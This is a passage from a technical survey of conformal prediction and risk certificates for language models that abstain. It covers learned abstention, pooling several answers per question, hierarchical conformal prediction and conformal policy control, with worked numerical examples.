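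Screening also cannot supply a correct answer that the model never samples. Xu and colleagues note that the sets produced by *SConU* and related methods can therefore reach the target coverage only if that target is below the share of calibration questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct.

### Learning when to abstain

The methods so far do not change the model and set a threshold on a score. Another approach is to learn the abstention rule. CAP, a 2025 method, learns which risk levels to use for conformal prediction instead of fixing one level, such as 10%. It does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase the reward it receives.

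A learned level can be more useful than a fixed one, but the usual proof does not cover it. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and every hard question has a larger misfit value than every easy one. If the learned rule uses a level of 5% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, the average level is 12.5%, but the sets miss the correct answer to 20% of all questions. This is because the cut-off for hard questions is the value that 20% of all questions exceed, and those questions are all hard, so the sets miss the correct answer to 40% of the hard questions. To know the real error rate, the operator has to freeze the learned rule and test it as a whole on new labelled questions.

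The model itself can also learn to say "I don't know". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published a controlled comparison of this approach with a learned filter in October 2026. They gave the model Qwen3 14B a required confidence $\tau$ with each question and scored its response as follows:

- A correct answer earns $1-\tau$.
- A wrong answer loses $\tau$.
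- An abstention earns 0.

If an answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected score is $p-\tau$, so answering is better than abstaining only if $p$ is above $\tau$. This is Chow's reject rule again, with an abstention loss of $1-\tau$.

They trained four variants of the model by reinforcement learning, with three runs each, on 504 TriviaQA questions. The variants differed in how many sampled responses the training compared at once, whether the model saw each question with one value of $\tau$ or several, and whether the reward followed the stated $\tau$ or stayed fixed at 0.75.

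For the learned filter, they trained a separate copy of the original model on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to predict whether an answer was correct. This left the original model's answers unchanged. They used 500 further questions to convert the copy's output to a probability, and the system released an answer if that probability exceeded $\tau$. The baseline filter did the same with the original model's own judgment of whether its answer was true.

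The table shows results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, with $\tau$ at 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The answer rate and score are averages over both values, and the selective risk is calculated on all released answers pooled together.

| System | Answer rate | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the value of $\tau$ | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
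| Four variants of reinforcement learning | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Baseline filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The learned filter answered more questions than the baseline filter and made fewer errors. It scored 0.018 higher, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. The three planned comparisons between variants of reinforcement learning were inconclusive, since all their intervals included zero and the direction of the difference varied between runs. All four variants abstained far more often than the original model and had a much lower selective risk, but none had a higher average score than the baseline filter.

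Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty with the reward. Training compares each sampled response with the others to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher $\tau$ lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancels it out. The model therefore learns the penalty for errors only from questions it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains from. The results do not rule out that different or longer training would work better.

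Neither approach transferred well to NQ-Open, a set of questions from a search engine. The learned filter answered 9.5% of them, got 43% of those wrong, and had an average score of −0.012, slightly below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on everything. Part of the shortfall came from the marking, which required an exact match with a reference answer. In a check of 150 responses, one person reviewing labels proposed by ChatGPT accepted 40 that this rule had marked wrong. The responses were not a random sample. These corrections barely changed the advantage on TriviaQA and did not establish a positive score on NQ-Open.

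### Why training cancels an old threshold

Suppose the company trains its model to abstain but keeps its earlier threshold of 0.7. The certificate for that threshold applied to the distribution $P(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,r(z\mid x,a)$, but training replaces $\pi$ with a new policy, which changes the scores, the errors and the relation between them.

The certificate can fail after training even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that before training, the system released 120 of 200 answers, 12 of them wrong, and withheld another 40 that scored 0.6, 16 of them wrong. Training often makes a model's samples agree more. If this raises the score of those 40 answers to 0.9, the system releases 160 answers with 28 errors, and the selective risk rises from 10% to 17.5%.

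Selective risk can rise even if training only turns some answers into abstentions. Suppose the trained model withholds 60 of the 108 correct answers it used to release, but only 2 of the 12 wrong ones. It now releases 48 correct and 10 wrong answers, so selective risk rises from 10% to 17%. Joint risk falls from 6% to 5%. A bound on joint risk computed before training still holds in this special case, because no question has gained a released error. It may not hold after reinforcement learning, which also changes the answers themselves.

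The company can restore the guarantee by freezing the trained policy, drawing new answers to questions that played no part in the training, and having those answers marked. The exact binomial certificate then applies again, as it does for any frozen policy. The company can reuse its old 200 questions if it kept them out of the training and out of any choice between versions of the model. Otherwise it needs new questions, because the trained model may do better on the old ones than on those its staff will ask.

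The same applies to a newly trained score, even if the answers come from the same model. Terven and colleagues kept separate questions for training, calibration and testing, but their method for converting scores to probabilities has no finite-sample guarantee. At a $\tau$ of 0.85, the learned filter answered 20.9% of the TriviaQA test questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. A single run at these rates on 2,000 questions would release about 418 answers, 47 of them wrong, and a binomial test would certify a selective risk of at most 15% with 95% confidence. With 500 questions, the same rates would give about 104 released answers and 12 errors, and the test would fail with a p-value of 0.20. The certificate would cover only questions like those in TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, at the same $\tau$, 34% of the filter's released answers were wrong.

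## Several calibration answers to the same question (2023 to 2026)

The certificates for a frozen model so far use only one marked answer per question, leaving nine-tenths of the experts' 2,000 marks unused. The company can make some use of the rest, but it cannot count every mark as an independent observation.

### Eighty errors in 1,200 answers

Suppose the company computes each question's score from a separate batch of unmarked samples, so it releases or withholds all ten marked answers to a question together. At a threshold of 0.7, it releases answers to 120 of the 200 questions. If it uses one marked answer to each of these and 8 are wrong, it cannot certify a selective risk of at most 10%, because the exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.14.

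Now suppose that the ten answers to each question are either all right or all wrong. Pooling them gives 80 errors in 1,200 answers. The error rate is still 6.7%, but the same test returns a p-value of about 0.00003 and an upper bound of 8.0%. The company seems to meet its target by a wide margin, although the nine extra answers to each question added no information about the error rate.

At the 5% level, the pooled test allows up to 102 errors in 1,200, which here means 10 questions out of 120 answered wrongly. A system with a true selective risk just above 10% will get 10 or fewer questions wrong about 34% of the time. The company would therefore issue a false certificate at that rate while believing the rate was 5%.

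### The design effect

Most models fall between complete repetition and independence. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two answers to the same question, and let $r$ be the selective risk. For $n$ released questions with $m$ answers each, the variance of the observed error rate is

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

because each of a question's $m$ answers contributes its own variance and a covariance with each of the other $m-1$. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives an effective sample size, like the one for importance weights. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.6$ the factor is 6.4, so 1,200 answers count as about 188.

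The correlation depends on where the questions lie relative to the knowledge boundary. Given the question, sampled answers are independent and each is right with probability $p(x)$, so

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,p(x)}{r(1-r)},$$

with the variance taken over released questions. It is 0 if the model is equally reliable on all of them, and 1 if it always gets each question right or always gets it wrong. With a selective risk of 10%, $\rho$ would be 0.6 if the model were wrong 64% of the time on about 16% of the released questions and never wrong on the others.

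The figure of 188 is an approximation, and using it in the binomial test does not give a finite-sample guarantee, because the number of errors does not follow a binomial distribution with 188 trials even if $\rho$ is known. The company also has to estimate $\rho$, mostly from the few questions with errors. If it had 200 answers to 20 questions and all were right, it could not estimate $\rho$ at all. The 200 answers might then carry no more information than 20 independent answers, and a certificate requires at least 29.

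### Average set coverage and its spread

Conformal prediction has a similar problem, although it does not count errors. In the method that deletes doubtful claims, for example, each sampled reply has its own calibration value. If the company pools the values of ten replies to each question, the pooled values come in related groups of ten, so they are not exchangeable with the value of a reply to a new question.

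Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out the extreme case of $b$ independent groups, each containing $m$ identical values. The $k$-th smallest pooled value is then the $\lceil k/m\rceil$-th smallest of the $b$ distinct ones, so the realised set coverage follows the distribution

$$\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(\lceil k/m\rceil,\; b+1-\lceil k/m\rceil\bigr).$$

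This is exact for any number of groups if the values have a continuous distribution and the new value is drawn independently from it. For a target of 90%, the company's cut-off would be the 1,801st of its 2,000 values, which is the 181st of the 200 distinct values. Its set coverage then follows Beta(181, 20), exactly as if it had drawn one reply per question. The average is still about 90%, but the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 2,000 independent values. Ramos and colleagues simulated changes of scale and time series but not groups, so only the proof supports this result.

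For partial dependence, Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves a large-sample formula. If $p$ is the target set coverage and $n$ now counts all the pooled values, the variance of the realised set coverage is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho_I(p)\bigr].$$

Here $\rho_I(p)$ is the correlation between one value falling below the true cut-off and another value in the same group doing so. The proof assumes that the groups are independent and come from the same distribution, that members within each group are interchangeable, that values are continuous, and that the new value comes from a new group. It lets the number of groups grow while their size stays fixed.

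Noonan checked the formula in 20,000 simulated samples for each of several correlations, with 50 groups of four normally distributed values and a target of 90%.

| Correlation between values | Correlation at the cut-off | Effective sample size | Simulated standard deviation | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 129 | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
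| 0.8 | 0.51 | 79 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |

The first two columns differ because the spread depends on whether two values fall on the same side of the cut-off. Using the correlation between the values themselves would overstate the spread at intermediate correlations in this simulation, but it can also understate it in other cases. For example, suppose a group has two members, the first with value $U$ and the second with value $U$ or $1-U$ with equal probability. The values are uncorrelated, yet at a 90% target the grouping raises the variance by 44%.

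The effective sample size also depends on the threshold, so a value the company calculates for one threshold may be wrong for another. In a collection of news stories, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for a threshold at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

The requirement of continuous values rules out many agreement scores, since a match count from ten answers takes only a few values. In Noonan's example of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, the variable took nine values and was zero for 67% of the partial solutions. Resampling whole questions instead of single partial solutions raised the standard deviation of set coverage by only 9%. After Noonan added random noise to break the ties, the same change raised it 4.5-fold, compared with the 5.6-fold increase the formula predicted. The variable stood in for the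 original calibration score, so these figures describe the method more than any deployed system.

Dependence within questions affects average coverage much less than it affects the spread. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, prove a bound that applies to the company's pooled cut-off if every question has the same number of replies. Average set coverage is then at least $0.9-0.9/201$, or 89.55%, whatever the dependence within questions. In one of Noonan's calculations, with 50 groups of four and a correlation at the cut-off of about 0.5, grouping lowered the average by 0.3 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Pooling therefore does little harm if an operator needs only a marginal guarantee, but it can be badly misleading if the operator needs a high-probability guarantee.

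Unequal group sizes can do more harm to the average, because pooling gives more weight to questions with more answers. In the data on partial solutions, the same cut-off had 89.1% coverage when each row counted equally, but 84.1% when each question did. A company that sampled more answers to some kinds of question than to others could see a similar gap.

### Drawing one answer per question

The simplest fix is to draw one answer at random for each question, as the company has done so far. Every classical guarantee then applies. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) call this "subsampling once" in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*.

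However, the result depends on the draw. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on the same data, and the upper end of the 90% prediction interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6. The company must choose one draw before looking at the marks, because redrawing until the test passes would invalidate the certificate.

Repeated subsampling reduces the effect of chance by averaging the p-values from many such samples. In that simulation, it narrowed the range to between 2.4 and 2.7. The average of valid p-values may not be valid, but twice the average always is. Dunn and colleagues could therefore guarantee set coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, though coverage in simulations was close to $1-\alpha$. Lee and colleagues later proved that prediction sets have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ if the group sizes are also exchangeable. Their proof does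 not apply to the binomial certificate, so the company would still have to double the average there. In the opening example, every draw gives 8 errors and a p-value of 0.14, so the doubled average is 0.28.

Some methods avoid the problem by using the extra answers only to compute a score, so each question counts as one observation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) samples 20 answers to each multiple-choice medical question and computes a single calibration value from them. If 17 of them choose the correct option, the value is $1-17/20$, or 0.15. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups the sampled responses by meaning, returns a representative of the largest group, and grades only that response.

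### Averaging the joint loss

The company can use all the marks if it wants a bound on joint risk. It compares each of the ten answers with the other nine to get a score, as it would do for the one answer it releases in use. For a threshold $\lambda$, let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the share of the ten answers to question $i$ that the system would release and that are wrong. The company then applies conformal risk control to these 200 averages. The rule bounds the risk of a single new answer for the following reasons:

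1. The questions are exchangeable, each taken with its block of ten answers, so the functions $L_i$ are exchangeable too. They lie between 0 and 1 and can only fall as the threshold rises. Conformal risk control therefore keeps the expected value of $L_{201}(\hat\lambda)$ for a new question at or below $\alpha$.
2. The system draws ten answers to the new question and picks one at random as the candidate for release. The calibrated threshold $\hat\lambda$ does not depend on which one it picks.
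3. Given the ten answers, the chance that the chosen one passes the threshold and is wrong is exactly $L_{201}(\hat\lambda)$. Averaging over questions and calibration samples gives a joint risk of at most $\alpha$.

For a joint-risk target of 5%, the condition is $(\sum_i L_i+1)/201\le0.05$, which allows 90 released errors among the 2,000 answers. With one answer per question, the limit was 9 errors among 200 answers. Treating all 2,000 answers as separate observations would allow 99 errors, which guarantees only that the average joint risk is at most 5.4%.

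The company has to average the joint loss, not the error rate among the released answers to each question. Suppose the system would release all ten answers to one question, all correct, and only one answer to another, which is wrong. The two error rates average 50%, but only 1 in 11 released answers is wrong.

Averaging does not make selective risk easier to control, because the corresponding loss is still not monotone in the threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) addresses this problem, but only asymptotically.

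### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Lee and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They call data hierarchically exchangeable if the groups are exchangeable with one another and the members of each group are exchangeable among themselves. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every group the same total weight. With $K$ calibration groups, each value in a group of size $N_k$ has weight

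$$\frac{1}{(K+1)N_k},$$

and the remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to infinity, to stand for the new group. The cut-off is the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile. For the company this is the 1,809th of 2,000 values, instead of the 1,801st under naive pooling. Average set coverage is then at least 90%, and at most about 91% if values from different questions never tie.

The same rule controls joint risk. The company gives every right answer the lowest possible calibration value and every wrong answer its reliability score, then releases new answers that score above the cut-off. A calibration answer's value exceeds the cut-off only if the answer is released and wrong, so the weights must meet the same condition as for the averaged joint loss.

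Lee and colleagues compared the methods in 500 simulated trials with a target of 80%. The table shows the results for 50 calibration groups of five. The last column is calculated from their standard errors and includes a little noise from the test set.

| Method | Average set coverage | Average interval width | Spread of set coverage between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 81.3% | 3.84 | 3.1 points |
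| Pooling with equal weight per group | 79.5% | 3.69 | 3.4 points |
| Subsampling once | 80.5% | 3.85 | 5.6 points |
| Double conformal | 96.3% | 6.34 | 1.3 points |

Double conformal, another method of Dunn and colleagues, splits the permitted error equally within and between groups, which makes its intervals far too wide. Hierarchical conformal prediction and subsampling had nearly the same average width, so the extra observations mainly made the threshold vary less between samples. With only ten calibration groups of two observations each, hierarchical conformal prediction was more conservative and averaged 85.5% coverage, while pooling fell to 76.6%.

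These guarantees are marginal. Noonan gives a finite-sample bound for high-probability guarantees that allows any dependence among answers to the same question. To be 95% confident of at least 90% set coverage, the company would need to use the 1,975th of its 2,000 values as the cut-off, which leaves about 1% of the values above it. If it kept only one answer per question, it could use the 188th of 200, which leaves 6% above. Discarding nine-tenths of the marks would therefore usually give smaller sets. Noonan's bound must hold even if the extra answers are copies, so a low correlation does not tighten it.

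Repeated answers allow a kind of guarantee that single answers cannot give. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the set misses for question $x$. If $a(x)$ averages 10%, it can still exceed 50% for up to 20% of questions. A variant by Lee and colleagues keeps the average of $a(x)^2$ at or below $\alpha^2$, which lowers that limit to 4% when $\alpha$ is 10%. It calibrates on the smaller misfit value in every pair of answers to a question, because both answers miss exactly when the smaller value exceeds the cut-off. The answers must be independent given the question, so the company could not score them by comparing them with each other.

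In simulations with an 80% target, the stricter guarantee lowered the average miss rate only from 19.8% to 19.2% when the score suited the data, but the rate had to fall to 10% when the score was a poor fit. The guarantee would be most demanding for a language model that repeats its errors every time. Then $a(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and a target of $\alpha=10\%$ allows misses on at most 1% of questions.

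### More answers or more questions

The design effect limits what extra answers can add. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $n/\rho$. With 120 released questions and $\rho=0.6$, it changes as follows:

| Answers per question | Marks | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 240 | 150 |
| 5 | 600 | 176 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 188 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 199 |

The limit is 200 because further answers to the same 120 questions make the estimate of the model's reliability on those questions more precise, but give no information about its reliability on other questions.

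For a fixed number of marks, it is best to spread them over as many questions as possible. At an error rate of 10%, 2,000 marks on separate questions give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for 200 questions with ten answers each and $\rho=0.6$. A new question can cost more than a mark, though, since an expert may first have to research the right answer. If that costs as much as $c$ marks, minimising the variance for a given budget leads to

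$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

With $c=10$ and $\rho=0.6$, it is best to mark two or three answers per question. Marking ten per question would cost about a third more than marking three for the same precision. Identical short answers need to be marked only once, but they also add the least information.

Extra answers also don't reduce the minimum of nine calibration questions needed for a 90% conformal guarantee. With eight questions and a thousand answers to each, the new question still has a ninth of the weight. This is more than the 10% error allowance, so the prediction set has to contain every possible answer.

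In the opening example, the company did not get a certificate with ten times as many answers, but doubling the number of questions could have been enough. If it had planned for 240 released questions, with one answer to each, and found the same error rate, it would have had 16 errors. The exact binomial test would then give a p-value of 0.047, low enough to certify a selective risk of at most 10%.

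## Choosing a new policy with answers from an old one (2024 to 2026)

The company's marked answers are its best evidence for choosing a new prompt or model version, and its only labels for bounding the risk of the one it chooses. Using them for both is the third of the four breaches. Importance weights correct for a new policy only if the company fixed that policy without looking at the marks, so they do not correct for a policy picked because it made few errors on the marked answers.

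### Weights when the calibration answers shape the policy

Fannjiang and colleagues studied the simplest form of this problem in 2022 and called it feedback covariate shift. They applied their work to biomolecular design, where a model learns from laboratory measurements of molecules and then proposes new ones. The distribution of the proposals depends on the calibration data, but the relation between a molecule and its measured property does not change. In the company's case, the input is the question and answer together, and the label is the mark. The policy depends on the earlier answers, but the marking rule stays the same.

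The weights can take this into account. Suppose again that someone has shuffled the 200 old answers together with a new one. If answer $i$ were the new one, the company would have chosen its policy from the other 200 observations, and it might have chosen differently. Provided the choice does not depend on the order of the observations, the weight of answer $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{cal}}(a_i\mid x_i)},$$

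where $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy that the company would have chosen from all the observations except $i$.

The correction gives more weight to errors that changed the choice. For example, suppose prompt B narrowly beat prompt A. The March version gave one wrong answer with probability 20%, while prompt A gives it with probability 40% and prompt B with probability 10%. This error counted heavily against A, and without it the company would have chosen A, so its correct weight is 40%/20%, or 2. If the company had fixed prompt B beforehand, the weight would be 10%/20%, or 0.5.

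To compute these weights for each new answer, the company has to repeat its selection 400 times, leaving out each of the 200 old answers in turn, once for each of the two possible marks on the new answer. If the company selects its policy by fine-tuning, it has to train 400 models for each new answer.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the argument to every kind of dependence. Let $f$ be the joint density of all $n+1$ observations in the order in which they arrived. Take every order of the observed values that ends with $z_i$, and let $F_i$ be the sum of the density over those orders. Given the values but not their order, the probability that $z_i$ came last is

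$$p_i=\frac{F_i}{F_1+\dots+F_{n+1}}.$$

The denominator covers every possible order. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any joint density. A conformal set that uses the $p_i$ as weights, with the new observation's weight placed at infinity, therefore has an average set coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Exchangeability only makes the weights easy to compute, because all orders are then equally likely and every $p_i$ is $1/(n+1)$.

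Without such an assumption, the weights usually can't be computed. There are about $10^{377}$ ways to order 201 observations, and the company would have to know $f$, which conformal prediction normally doesn't require. The guarantee can also be uninformative. If the new policy gives an answer that no earlier policy could have given, that observation can have only one position in the order, so it gets all the weight and the prediction set contains every candidate.

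The calculation is easier when the operator causes the shift. The density $f$ is then the product of the probabilities with which each policy chose its answers and the probabilities of the marks given those answers. The operator knows the first set of probabilities, and the second set cancels. Suppose the company starts with 200 independent answers and updates its policy after every new one. The exact weights for the fifth new answer still involve about 340 billion terms. An approximation that keeps only the factors for the last two steps needs about 42,000 terms, but the finite-sample proof doesn't cover it.

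The 2024 paper tested such approximations on the design of fluorescent proteins. Starting from 32 measured proteins, a model proposed one more at each of five steps. The two-step approximation kept the coverage of its prediction sets above the target at every step, while coverage with ordinary conformal prediction and with the one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below the target at some steps. In a version with neural networks, the weighted intervals were sometimes infinitely wide because the proposals had moved too far from the calibration data.

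Another way to avoid listing every order is to sample some of them, as Nair and Janson did in their 2023 work on randomisation tests for adaptively collected data. A randomisation test compares the data with reshuffled versions and rejects a hypothesis if the real data look unusual among them. The test has to account for some orders being more likely than others when earlier results influenced later choices. A conformal set contains the candidate labels that such a test does not reject. Nair and Janson's conformal method uses random sampling for data with discrete values, and it too assumes that the distribution of a label given its input stays the same.

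### Picking the policy with the lowest estimated risk

All these methods describe the uncertainty of a policy the operator has already chosen. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that using the results to choose the policy creates a further dependence, which the weights do not account for.

Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated risk raises the same problem as the twenty prompts, because the lowest estimate tends to be too low. If ten candidate policies each have a true joint risk of 12%, and the estimates have independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lowest estimate will be 8.9% on average. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse. Because of it, a guarantee that holds for each policy separately does not extend to the one with the lowest estimate.

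The company could avoid it by choosing a policy on half of its questions and certifying that policy on the other half. That would leave about 60 released answers, enough for a certificate only if at most one of them is wrong. The company could also fix a list of candidates in advance and correct for the number of tests, as Fannjiang and Park did in 2025 for models that generate designs. Prinster and colleagues instead reduce the choice to a single number, which they calibrate. The operator still trains the new policy on separate data, but needs no additional split to choose how far to move towards it.

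### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose true risk is at most $\alpha$ by assumption, and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, whose risk is unknown. The optimised policy can come from any training procedure, but the two policies must be able to give the same answers. If they are not, mixing a small share of the safe policy into the optimised one restores the overlap on the answers that the safe policy can give. A number $\beta$ then defines a policy in between:

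$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\{\pi_t(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

This formula caps the optimised policy's probability of each answer at $\beta$ times the safe policy's, then rescales the capped probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Abstaining can count as one of the possible answers. Suppose the safe policy answers each question with probability 20% and the optimised policy with probability 80%. At $\beta=2$, the cap on answering is 2 × 20%, or 40%, so the optimised policy's 80% is reduced to 40%. The cap on abstaining is 2 × 80%, or 160%, so its 20% probability of abstaining stays the same. These total 60%, and rescaling gives an answer rate of 40/60, or two thirds. If 30% of the answers are wrong under either policy, the joint risks are 6% for the safe policy, 24% for the optimised policy and 20% for the capped policy.

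| $\beta$ | Answer rate | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% |
| 4 (optimised policy) | 80% | 24% |

A company with a joint-risk target of 10% would choose $\beta=0.5$ if it knew these figures. But 30% of the released answers are wrong in every row, so no choice of $\beta$ would meet its actual target for selective risk. The method accepts any bounded loss, including Angelopoulos's loss for selective risk, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and $\alpha$ for an abstention. With that loss and a target of 10%, the safe policy has a risk of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%, which is above the target, so the policy is not safe in the required sense. The company would first need a policy whose selective risk is at most 10%, even if it answers few questions.

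### From the safe end upwards

To choose $\beta$, the operator reweights the safe policy's calibration data. In the first round, the weight of an observation is its probability under $\pi_t^{(\beta)}$ divided by its probability under $\pi_0$. With losses $L_i$ of at most $B$, a value of $\beta$ passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight that the new observation could have. The operator begins with the smallest $\beta$, which gives the safe policy, and raises it step by step until a value fails. The last value before that failure is the result.

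Suppose the safe policy answered 40 of the company's 200 calibration questions and got 12 wrong. At $\beta=0.5$, each answered question has a weight of 1.67 and each abstention 0.83. The left side is then $(12\times1.67+1.67)/(200+1.67)$, or 10.7%, which is just too high. The search stops at a $\beta$ of about 0.45, where the system answers 31% of questions and has a true joint risk of 9.3%.

The result depends heavily on those 40 answers. If only 8 of them had been wrong, the search would have continued to an answer rate of 45% and a true joint risk of 13.5%. With 40 answers and a true error rate of 30%, about one calibration sample in nine contains 8 or fewer errors. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is marginal and so holds on average over calibration samples rather than for each one.

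Starting the search from the safe end also matters, because the true risk may rise and fall as $\beta$ grows, and the estimate may dip below $\alpha$ by chance at some high value. A search from the safe end stops before reaching such a value, but one that started from the optimised policy and stopped at the first value to pass could select it.

Once the operator has chosen $\beta$, it can produce the new policy by rejection sampling, without retraining. At $\beta=2$, the system can draw from the optimised policy and accept every abstention and half of the answers, redrawing for the same question after each rejection. It accepts 60% of the draws, and two thirds of the accepted ones are answers. Drawing from the safe policy would also work, but the system would accept only 30% of the draws. For small $\beta$, the safe policy is more efficient to draw from. If the company later changes its risk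 tolerance, it can choose a new $\beta$ for the same two policies.

Long answers remain a problem because two versions of a model may rarely produce the same text. At $\beta=1$, the total before rescaling equals the overlap between the two policies, which is 1 minus their total variation distance. If the overlap is only 1%, the system needs about 100 draws for each release. The largest possible weight is $\beta$ divided by the same total, so even with clipping it could reach 100, and this bound grows as the overlap shrinks.

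### Generalised conformal risk control

The search relies on a result for a parameter $\lambda$, such as a score threshold, where larger values are meant to be safer. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest value that passes. The generalised version by Prinster and colleagues chooses the smallest value for which all larger values also pass. The two rules agree if the loss never increases as $\lambda$ increases.

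The stricter rule still does not guarantee a risk of $\alpha$ for every bounded loss. In one counterexample, written here for a target of 10% and a maximum loss of 15%, three exchangeable questions have these losses:

| Setting | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least cautious) | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 (safe) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

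Suppose question 3 is the new one. At setting 3, the two calibration losses are zero, and adding the maximum of 15% for the new question gives an average of 5%, which passes. Setting 2 has an average of 12.5% and fails. The rule therefore chooses setting 3, where question 3 has a loss of 15%. The same happens when either of the other two questions is new, so the expected loss is 15%.

Two further conditions limit the damage. The loss must be smooth, changing by at most $K$ times the change in $\lambda$. The choice must also be stable, which means that replacing one question moves the chosen $\lambda$ by at most $\epsilon$ on average. The theorem then states that

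$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha+K\epsilon .$$

The proof compares the chosen setting with the one the rule would choose if it knew all $n+1$ losses. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ at that setting, and at any more cautious setting that does not depend on which question is new. The actual choice is always at least as cautious, but it shifts slightly depending on which question is new. Stability limits this shift, and smoothness limits how much it can raise the loss.

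Angelopoulos's result for non-monotone losses, which appeared at about the same time, uses the change in loss when a question is removed. Neither theorem is a special case of the other. The smoothness condition is awkward for right-or-wrong answers because the loss jumps when the threshold passes an answer's score. On a grid of thresholds 0.01 apart, the loss can jump by 1 between neighbouring thresholds, so $K$ is 100. If replacing a question moved the threshold by one grid step in 2% of cases, the bound would add 2 percentage points.

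### The guarantee for the clipped policy

In conformal policy control, $\beta$ changes the probabilities of the answers but not their losses, so the smoothness condition applies to the policy. Clipping satisfies this condition automatically. If $\beta$ rises by 5%, each capped probability rises by at most 5%, and so does their total. After rescaling, the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most 1.05 in either direction.

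The second theorem uses this fact. Let $\epsilon$ be the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration observation is replaced. With exact weights and a loss between 0 and $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t]\le\alpha+\max\{\alpha,\,B-\alpha\}\,\epsilon .$$

With a target of 10% and right-or-wrong marks, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 0.9. Replacing one of the 12 errors in the example with a correct answer would raise $\beta$ from 0.45 to 0.51, an increase of about 13%. Most replacements have a much smaller effect because only 6% of the calibration questions contain an error. If the average change were 2%, the bound on joint risk would be 11.8%. The true $\epsilon$ depends on the unknown distribution, so the company cannot calculate the bound directly from its data. Prinster and colleagues describe a way to lower the working target to allow for instability when $K$ is known,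 and state that the approach also applies to policy control.

The theorem also assumes that the safe policy passes the test on every calibration sample. In the example, it passes with up to 19 errors in 200 questions, but a policy with a true joint risk of 6% makes more errors than that in about 2% of samples. When the safe policy fails the test, the system keeps it anyway, which is harmless if the assumption about its true risk is right.

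A larger gap arises after the first round, when several earlier policies have produced the calibration data. The exact weights are then sums over permutations again. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier policies as one mixture, estimate the rescaling totals from samples, and replace $w_{\max}$ with the largest weight in a sample. This sampled maximum can be far too small if the new policy favours answers that the old ones almost never gave. The finite-sample theorem does not cover these approximations, so they have to be tested experimentally.

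### Three experiments

The experiment closest to the company's problem keeps the policy fixed. Cherian and colleagues had split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into claims and labelled the claims. Prinster and colleagues removed those that scored below a threshold and defined the loss as the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share by removing a true claim, so ordinary conformal risk control gives no guarantee for this loss.

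Generalised conformal risk control kept the average loss at or below every target over 25 random splits. It never retained fewer true claims than Learn Then Test or conformal risk control with each question's loss forced to be monotone, and it often retained many more. Learn Then Test was more cautious partly because it offers a high-probability guarantee. The experiment supports the generalised threshold rule but provides no evidence about reweighting answers from one language model policy to another.

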